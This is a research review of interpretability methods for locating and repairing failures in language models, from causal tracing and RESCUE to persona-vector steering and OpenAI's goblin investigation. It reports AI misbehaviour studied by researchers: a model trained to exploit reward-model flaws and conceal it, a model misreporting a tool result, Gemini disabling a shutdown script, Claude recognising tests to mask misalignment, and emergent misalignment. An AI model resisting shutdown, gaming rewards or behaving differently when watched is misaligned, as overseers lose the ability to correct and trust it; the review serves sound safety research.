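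The low consistency of the neuron circuits may be a smaller problem than it looks. A circuit with 10% of a model's neurons contains about 23,000 to 35,000 of them, so the 3.9% that are shared still number roughly 900 to 1,400, and removing them did hurt the task. Li and Subramani found low consistency at every circuit size they tried, but the smallest was 1% of the model's neurons, more than ten times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. Many of the neurons in each circuit may hardly matter. SAE features don't seem to solve the problem, since Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features aren't both consistent and specific either.

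### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where tracing locates it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested this assumption fact by fact on GPT-J. If the assumption were right, editing a layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there than for other facts.

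They found essentially no such relationship. Success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but knowing the tracing result for the individual fact barely improved predictions of success. Meng and colleagues' average map can still be correct. Some layers are easier to edit than others, even for facts that tracing locates elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success for only one kind, in which the edited model had to give the right answer even after noise had corrupted the subject's name. That task closely resembles tracing itself, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

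An edit can change a model's answer even if the block it changes had little to do with the original answer. This is partly because each block in a transformer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one block can cancel what another block adds. Suppose three blocks add 0.5, 3 and 0.5 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", for a total of 4. Tracing would pick out the middle block. But an edit that changes the first block's contribution from 0.5 to −4 brings the total to −0.5, and the model answers "Paris".

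Tracing also restores activations, whereas editing changes weights. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added. If restoring it brings back the right answer, the information was present at layer 15, but the weights that supplied it may be in any layer up to that point.

Later work has made it clearer that "where is the fact?" combines several questions. A researcher may be able to read the fact from some part of the network (probing), change the answer by intervening on that part's activations (steering), or change it by editing the weights there. Being able to do one of these doesn't mean the researcher can do the others. Sadeghi and Becker showed this for probing and steering, and the *RepTran* tests suggest something similar for weights, since different choices of weights worked about equally well.

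AlphaEdit performs better with the *LOKI* algorithm, which shows that the choice of layer still matters. But Li and Subramani's results are another reason for caution, because a block that is important for recalling one fact is probably important for unrelated tasks too.

### Tracing an error back to training examples

A network's weights come from its training data, so one can ask which examples pushed them toward a wrong answer. The direct test is to remove an example, train the network again and see whether the error goes away. Doing this for millions of examples is out of the question, so influence functions estimate the result from the network that already exists. When one removes example z from n training examples, the weights change by approximately

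Δθ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of the loss on the failing input gives the estimated effect on the failure.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its prediction, and it learns from the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 by minimising half the squared error. It predicts their average, 2, although the right answer is 1. H is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, so the formula estimates that removing the 6 would lower the prediction by 0.8. Removing one of the 1s would raise it by an estimated 0.2. Retraining without the 6 actually lowers the prediction by 1, and retraining without one of the 1s raises it by 0.25. The estimates are therefore too small, but they correctly identify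 the 6 as the harmful example.

In a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing an example barely moves the weights. If a thousand similar examples cause an error together, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

Adebayo used influence functions to find the training examples whose labels most affect a measure of unequal treatment, such as a difference in calibration between groups. In the same thesis, however, Adebayo found that ordinary explanation methods could not identify wrong labels.

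Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, go from finding harmful examples to erasing their effect. They treat training as giving a probability to every possible setting of the weights. If D is the training data and C is a set of suspect examples, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

One can undo the effect of a suspect training example, C, by dividing the probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives C, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two settings, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 after training. A gives C a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.1. Dividing gives 1 for A and 2 for B, which rescale to one third and two thirds, so B is the more probable setting without C.

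Tanno and colleagues' method first looks for training examples whose removal would make the network more likely to get the known failures right. It then updates the network to erase the influence of those examples, using approximations from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new data without losing what it learned before. Influence functions are a special case of this framework. Tanno and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives at finding harmful examples and at fixing failures in a way that generalised.

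These methods all require the training data. Companies rarely publish the data behind their language models, so outsiders usually can't use the methods. A developer who has the data may still not know what to look for in it.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study.

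1. They take an activation h from one layer of the original model.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. At that stage the descriptions typically account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, rising to 60% to 80% by the end of training.

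The training objective doesn't reward a description for being true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the word was not the cause. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model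 was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers thought this looked like a model that had learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues. They suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more directly, but the descriptions had at least helped the researchers decide what to search for.

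The descriptions also helped explain the misreported tool result. They suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user. That reading is plausible, but it rests on descriptions that are often wrong about details.

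One description of the activations for a two-line poem about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Longer training did not make such inventions less common. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme of a text rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model is computing. They therefore recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods.

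One such method is to edit a description and use the change to steer the model. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of the poem, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

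### A test with a hidden cause

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 flaws in the reward models that score a chatbot's replies during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the paper claimed that reward models prefer this. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the single cause of its many odd behaviors.

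According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with an NLA and no access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected it to the other habits.

Despite the gain, the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to reward models, whereas one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through produced descriptions of particular habits but not their common cause. A developer who found no cause therefore could not rule one out.

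Searching the training data sometimes worked better. When the agent could search only the initial training text, which contained the fictional documents, it often searched for a term like "reward model" and found them almost at once. Adding an NLA didn't improve on this. When the agent could also search the later training data, it did worse, because it assumed the cause was there and mostly searched that part. An NLA did help then. An NLA therefore seems most useful when the data is unavailable or when an investigator doesn't know where in it to look.

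The computation required also limits its use. Training an NLA for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change in the aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team had tried to break networks into understandable components and work out how these interact, hoping eventually to explain a network completely. That has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't mention in their written reasoning and finding the root causes of unwanted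 behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey gives two practical reasons. The first is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text is a poorer guide to why they acted as they did. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The second is that models have taken harmful actions against real people and systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

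Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

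## Does knowing the cause lead to a better repair?

A developer who has examples of a failure and the correct answers for them can fine-tune the network on those examples without knowing why it failed. A repair guided by interpretability is worth the extra work only if it fixes more of those failures, makes fewer correct answers wrong, or works when there is no data for fine-tuning.

A repair can succeed even if the developer is wrong about the cause, so a successful repair doesn't show that knowing the cause helps. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which editing a single attention head was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, although the attempt to locate the behaviour had clearly failed. Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. The only fair way to test whether knowing the cause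 leads to a better repair is to compare the repaired networks.

### Removing features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) chose a problem that fine-tuning on the available data could not solve. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels fit gender and profession equally well, and the classifier could get every example right from gender alone.

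Their method, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgement:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that most affect the classifier's answers. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
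4. If necessary, train the altered classifier a little more on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier answered "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Follows gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
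|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

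Concept bottleneck probing is an older method that lets a classifier see only how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts.

Because the four groups are the same size, one can calculate the accuracy for each pair of groups below from the first two columns. With SHIFT, accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 24.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5%, since gender had been a reliable clue for those groups. Further training brought these figures to 91.1% and 95.1%.

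SHIFT did what fine-tuning on the same labels could not. But the last row shows that ordinary training works just as well when someone has collected balanced biographies, so the person's judgement made up for the lack of balanced data but was no better than having it. Marks and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with simply deleting names and pronouns from the biographies. Deleting them would require knowing in advance that gender was the problem, whereas a person using SHIFT can discover it by reading the features.

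Choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced labels, but the method depended on features that a person could understand. When the researchers tried the same procedure with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. A larger model with a harder task would probably have far more than 67 features to read.

### Tuning only the located weights

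Another approach is to find the responsible weights and fine-tune only those, which Zhang and colleagues call targeted optimization. One of their examples, LANDeRMT, fine-tunes a translation model through only the neurons most relevant to a given language pair, so that improving one pair does less harm to the others.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, apply the idea to wrong answers. They worked with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and took most of their failures from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For each problem a model got wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected the model's answer with as few changes as possible. In one problem, a shopper gets 20% off a leaf blower that costs $200. The model took off $20, so Gemini changed this to $40 and corrected the total from $310 to $290. The researchers also kept each model's answers to the problems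 it got right.

An MLP block in these models has three weight matrices, and each row of a matrix computes one number. RESCUE looks for rows that improve the answers when switched off.

1. **Learn a mask.** Freeze the weights and give every row a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to lower L_corrected + λ·L_clean, plus terms that favour switching off rows the right answers do not need. L_corrected is low when the model gives the corrected answers a high probability, and L_clean is low when it still gives a high probability to answers that were already right. Each switch is a continuous number underneath, so it has a gradient, but the model always runs with the number rounded to 0 or 1. A cap limits how many rows can be off in each matrix.
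2. **Refine it on free-running answers.** The model has so far only scored text that someone else wrote, as in the teacher-forced tests of fact editing. Now the masked model writes four answers of its own to each failed problem. Each answer gets a reward r for its final result and its reasoning, with another language model judging the reasoning. RESCUE computes (r − r̄)/s, where r̄ is the average of the four rewards and s is their standard deviation, and adjusts the mask to make answers with a positive value more likely. If one answer scores 1 and three score 0, the values are 1.73 and −0.58. RESCUE rejects changes that harm the answers that were already right.
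3. **Prune it.** Switch rows back on in groups, and leave them on if accuracy hardly changes.
4. **Tune the remaining rows.** Remove the mask and train only the rows that it still had switched off, using the corrected answers. All other weights stay fixed.

For a mixed set of maths failures, the final mask covered 1.40% of the rows in the Llama model and 1.49% in the Qwen model. Tuning those rows raised accuracy on the repair set from 6.0% to 75.5% for Llama and from 0% to 53.5% for Qwen. Switching the rows off, without changing any weights, achieved most of this improvement, raising accuracy to 69.0% for Llama and 50.5% for Qwen.

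The next table shows results on public benchmarks. LoRA is the ordinary fine-tuning used for comparison. For "First-stage rows", Liu and colleagues skipped steps 2 and 3 and tuned the rows found in step 1.

| Model | Repair | GSM8K | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 80% | 66.63% |
| | LoRA | 88% | 66.75% |
| | First-stage rows | 87% | 65.00% |
| | RESCUE | 91% | 66.63% |
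| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 73% | 62.38% |
| | LoRA | 50% | 56.63% |
| | First-stage rows | 73% | 60.00% |
| | RESCUE | 77% | 61.25% |

### How much the localisation contributed

The most impressive scores, those on the repair set, are also the least informative, because they appear to cover the whole set, three quarters of which was training data. A repair that fixed every training problem and only 2% of the others would score 75.5%. The GSM8K test problems are a better guide because none of them were used in the repair.

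On those problems the Qwen model gained 11 points with RESCUE and 8 with LoRA, so locating the rows added at most 3 points over plain fine-tuning. Even that gain is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues ran the comparison with one random seed and may have used small tests. All their public benchmark scores are whole numbers, which would fit tests of 100 questions each, and on a test of that size a 3-point advantage is three questions.

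A separate experiment in the same paper serves as a control, apparently by accident. Liu and colleagues repaired both models on medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. The training data contained no maths problems, but the Qwen model's GSM8K score still rose from 80% to 86% with RESCUE and to 85% with LoRA. More than half of the 11-point gain can therefore arise without finding or fixing any maths error, possibly because both repairs train the model to give short answers that end in a fixed format, which makes its final answer easier to score on any test.

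The medical repair hardly generalised. Accuracy on the repair sets rose from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama, while LoRA reached about 65%. On the public MedMCQA test, Qwen rose from 59% to 60%, the same as with LoRA, and Llama stayed at 59%, compared with 57% with LoRA. This makes some sense, because medical questions often depend on unrelated facts.

On the Llama model, RESCUE beat LoRA by a much larger margin, 27 points on GSM8K. LoRA made that model 23 points worse on the kind of problem it was trained on, and cut its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic from 73% to 38%. These drops look more like the result of badly chosen training settings than a limit of fine-tuning. A developer who saw them would lower the learning rate or add examples of right answers, and try again. RESCUE used such examples to choose its rows, along with feedback on the model's own attempts.

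Two other comparisons do suggest that the choice of rows matters. Tuning the first-stage rows with the same procedure gave a GSM8K score 4 points lower than RESCUE's on both models. Liu and colleagues also tested switching off rows on four narrow groups of problems. Average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5% with random sets of rows switched off, compared with 90% to 95% with RESCUE's sets of the same size switched off.

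However, the researchers only switched the random rows off and never tuned them. Random selection is a bad way to choose rows to delete, but training might still find good new values for them. The located part is also larger than "1.40%" suggests. The Llama model has about a million MLP rows, so RESCUE tuned nearly 15,000 of them. Each has at least 4,096 weights, for a total of at least 60 million, which is often more than LoRA trains. Until someone tunes 15,000 random rows on the same data, it will be unclear whether RESCUE works because it changes the right weights or because it changes only a limited number.

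### Whether the rows are the cause

If a set of rows causes a reasoning error, switching it off should help however the problem is worded. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten narrow patterns of failure, five for each model, such as problems about a quantity that changes several times. They had Gemini reword every problem, then switched off the rows located using the original wording.

| Pattern | Original wording | Reworded |
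|---|---|---|
| Changing quantities (Qwen) | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
| Average without the lowest score (Qwen) | 4% → 94% | 3% → 16% |
| Percentage risk (Llama) | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |
| Fees and change (Llama) | 24% → 94% | 15% → 75% |

The average gain on reworded problems was 46.2 points for Llama but only 15.0 for Qwen. When the researchers searched again using the reworded problems about changing quantities, they found rows whose removal raised Qwen's accuracy to 95%. The Qwen rows therefore seem to be related more to particular phrasing than to a faulty way of reasoning. With a million switches, a search can probably find many sets that produce the right answers to 100 similar problems.

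RESCUE caused fairly little damage elsewhere. Averaged over 20 repairs, the models kept 99.4% of their original score on the eight other benchmarks. However, fourteen of those repairs dealt with a single narrow pattern, and some repairs caused larger losses. Llama kept 98.2% after the mixed maths repair and 95.8% after the medical one.

Repairs also held up better when made in sequence than many fact edits do. When the researchers repaired five patterns one after another, no earlier repair lost more than 8 points. Afterwards, Qwen's average on the other benchmarks was almost unchanged. Llama's had fallen by 2 points, and its score on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, had dropped from 48% to 42%.

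### Locating weights that do not matter yet

Interpretability tools analyse the network before the repair, but the developer needs to know which weights will matter afterwards. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that localisation can therefore harm the repair. If a model lacks a skill, it has no circuit for that skill, so the tool selects weights that do something else. The developer then trains those weights and freezes the ones needed to learn the skill.

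Their remedy is to predict the importance of each part after training. They fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which shows the direction Δθ in which training moves the weights. They then extrapolate along it:

E_after ≈ E_now + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is a part's effect on the task, S is how quickly that effect changes as the weights change, and K sets how far to extrapolate. Since nobody knows how far training will go, the method averages the result over ten values of K.

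Suppose one neuron has an effect of 0.3 that training will not change. Another has an effect of 0.1, but its growth rate rises from 0.2 at the start of the whole distance to 0.6 at the end. Its predicted effect is 0.1 + ½(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. Ordinary localisation would choose the first neuron, while this method would choose the second.

Chen and colleagues report that their choices led to better fine-tuning than those of existing localisation methods on Mistral-7B, and that the method also worked on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its advantage over simply examining the briefly trained model was larger on harder tasks. A trial run on 10% of the data gave worse results than one on 1%. The argument applies most strongly to missing skills, because when a model has the skill but something interferes with it, the relevant parts already exist.

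### Preventing a failure during training

Fine-tuning can itself cause failures, and developers can sometimes predict them. A dataset may mix useful and harmful lessons in examples that are hard to separate. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Two methods from 2025 deal with this by changing activations during fine-tuning. Neither requires changes to the dataset or extra computation once the model is in use.

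The first uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits such as flattery. Developers can find a trait's vector by comparing the model's activations with and without a prompt that asks for the trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Although the vector pushes the model toward the unwanted trait, it reduces how much the weights need to change to fit the training examples. Suppose the examples have a flattery level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If the vector already raises the level to 5, the weights can stay as they are, and the level returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector.

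Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite and removes the concept from the activations while the model trains. For a single direction w of length 1, it replaces the activations h with h − (h·w)w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Because the model can't use the concept to fit the examples, strengthening it wouldn't reduce the training loss. According to the December 2025 post by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the project began as an attempt to stop a model, without changing the data, from learning a misleading cue that is present in every training example, a task much like the one in SHIFT. The researchers tried several ideas that failed, including removing the concept from the gradients, before arriving at CAFT.

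Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared both methods with simpler ones in nine settings. In one, they took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, translated the answers into French and fine-tuned a model on it. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Plain fine-tuning produces both the French answers and the misalignment, so any method that suppresses only the misalignment beats it.

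Inoculation prompting, which needs no access to the activations, is the more demanding comparison. The developer includes an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts, so that the bad behaviour looks like obedience, and removes the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents this as an easier alternative to steering because it changes only the prompts. Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a company's own training runs.

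On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse than both. But the researchers seem to have tested only one configuration of CAFT, whereas they picked the best of several versions of the other methods in some or all settings. Preventative steering had an advantage over inoculation prompting when a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait, for instance because the model refused to show it or did not yet have the ability. In three such settings, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of them.

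Each method has side effects. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. Inoculation prompting also left backdoors. Prompts that resembled the training instruction, or even negated it, could bring the unwanted trait back.

Riché and colleagues' own method did best overall, though they warn that the margins of error are wide. They train a set of LoRA weights to show only the unwanted trait, attach these weights while the model learns the task, and discard them afterwards. The principle is the same as in preventative steering, but the method requires only examples of the trait, without finding a direction or a cause inside the model.

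### Using a failure predictor as a reward

A probe that estimates whether a claim is false can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. For maths, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. For a long answer full of facts, someone has to look up each claim, which is expensive for millions of claims.

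In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes instead. They tested the method on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

1. Gemma writes long answers to questions from a dataset by Obeso and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the factual claims and checks them by searching the web.
2. The researchers train one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether each claim is invented.
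3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
4. Gemini grades a sample of these responses. Two more probes learn to predict its grades from the activations, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains Gemma to write better responses. The reward multiplies the probe's score by scores for being readable and on topic, so a response that fails on any of them earns little.

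The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. The retrained weights account for 10 of those 58 points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma is still writing it, which reduces hallucinations in the text that follows. The last 13 come from the corrections themselves. The last two effects, 48 points in total, require running the probes every time someone uses the model. With the original Gemma, the probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

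The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers. Of these, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

Prasad and colleagues checked the retrained model for side effects. It made about 63 factual claims per answer, as many as before, so it had not reduced its errors just by saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the two models and rated the retrained model's better in 50.9% of them. Scores on nine of the ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Repeated corrections within one answer occasionally made the text incoherent.

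The main advantage over ordinary training was cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every claim. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 responses from Gemma, the model the probes came from, the success rate was also nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma graded the responses itself. They do not report a comparison with fine-tuning Gemma directly on the claims that Gemini had checked, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point repair required the probes. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same procedure that had produced the training labels, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

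A model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the error. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the new model's responses. The new model could influence the score only through what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. They found no sign of evasion, but say it might appear with longer training.

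### The case for simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability partly because it was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. It now thinks researchers should choose a concrete task, measure success on it, and try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to work on important safety problems that researchers can test on today's models.

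The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. It expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to cope better with new kinds of input, but this mostly turned out to be false. Results on removing knowledge from models were also poor. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but says researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. That advice applies to repairing a known failure, because the developer already knows what the problem is.

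One of the team's examples shows that knowing the cause can lead to a repair without examining the network's internals. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team concluded that it did this because the two instructions conflicted, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

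In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's pre-release tests, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Better training data would be hard to produce, since the tests would have to be realistic enough that the model didn't recognise them as tests. But the most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

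The team still wants some researchers to continue with ambitious reverse-engineering. In the comments on the post, one critic objected that demanding practical benefits within about ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, whose uses nobody can foresee. The team concedes this might be true, but thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers to basic science than the field needs.

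### Corrections from experts

Barez's research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026) aims to use interpretability to let people who know nothing about neural networks correct them. He imagines a family doctor who uses a model for diagnosis, doubts one of its suggestions and asks why. The system explains in medical terms what happened inside the model, for example that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that the assumption does not hold for this patient's group, and says so.

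An AI agent would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals and locate the features or circuits responsible. It would try several kinds of repair in parallel, predict their side effects, apply the least harmful one and report the result. The change would be permanent, so the correction would help all later patients from the same group.

Barez contrasts this with prompting, whose effects are temporary, and with fine-tuning, which needs a carefully assembled dataset. He argues that each repair would need fewer examples than fine-tuning because the agent would know where in the network to make it. He also proposes a strict test for explanations: whether they help an expert notice that the model is wrong. An explanation fails this test if it persuades the expert to trust a wrong answer.

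Barez presents the agenda as a research plan, not a finished system. Existing tools do several of its steps badly. Localisation often fails to show where a repair will work, and editing a model's weights to change a fact rarely changes what the model says about the consequences of that fact. RESCUE's five successive repairs are encouraging, but each used 100 examples of one pattern rather than a single remark from a user.

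Barez and the DeepMind team agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both want to judge interpretability by whether it solves a practical problem. They disagree about how much of the network's internals a person needs to understand to solve it. Barez sees the explanation as what allows an expert to spot the mistake, while the DeepMind team sees it as one of several sources of evidence, and often not the one that takes the least work.

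Permanent corrections also depend heavily on whoever supplies them. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system explains that the model missed jet lag, which Barez treats as the more likely diagnosis, because it gave too little weight to the flight. The system then offers to steer the model accordingly in similar cases. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. The explanation is right that the flight matters, but the proposed repair would make the model more dangerous for the next patient with a clot. A check for side effects would catch this only if it included such a patient.

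## How do AI developers fix known failures in models people already use?

Companies that run large language models have the weights, the training data and records of how people use their products, so they can try fixes that outside researchers can't. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several of their repairs in detail. These accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the companies are reporting on their own work and usually changed several things at once. But they cover models in daily use, including some far larger than those in most published tests of repair.

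### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

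The habit was more obvious in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality setting that told the model to be playful and avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often in the average Nerdy response as in the average response without that setting.

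The instruction could explain some of this, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that taught the model to follow personality instructions. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Since the comparison was between answers to the same task, the higher scores can't be explained by creatures appearing more often in tasks that earn high scores anyway.

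This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it during training. Fine-tuning the model on its own goblin-filled answers could then strengthen the habit, since the model learns to mention goblins more often and some of its new answers may also become training data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

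OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the training data. Retiring the personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 without changing its weights. If former Nerdy users then got ordinary answers, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds.

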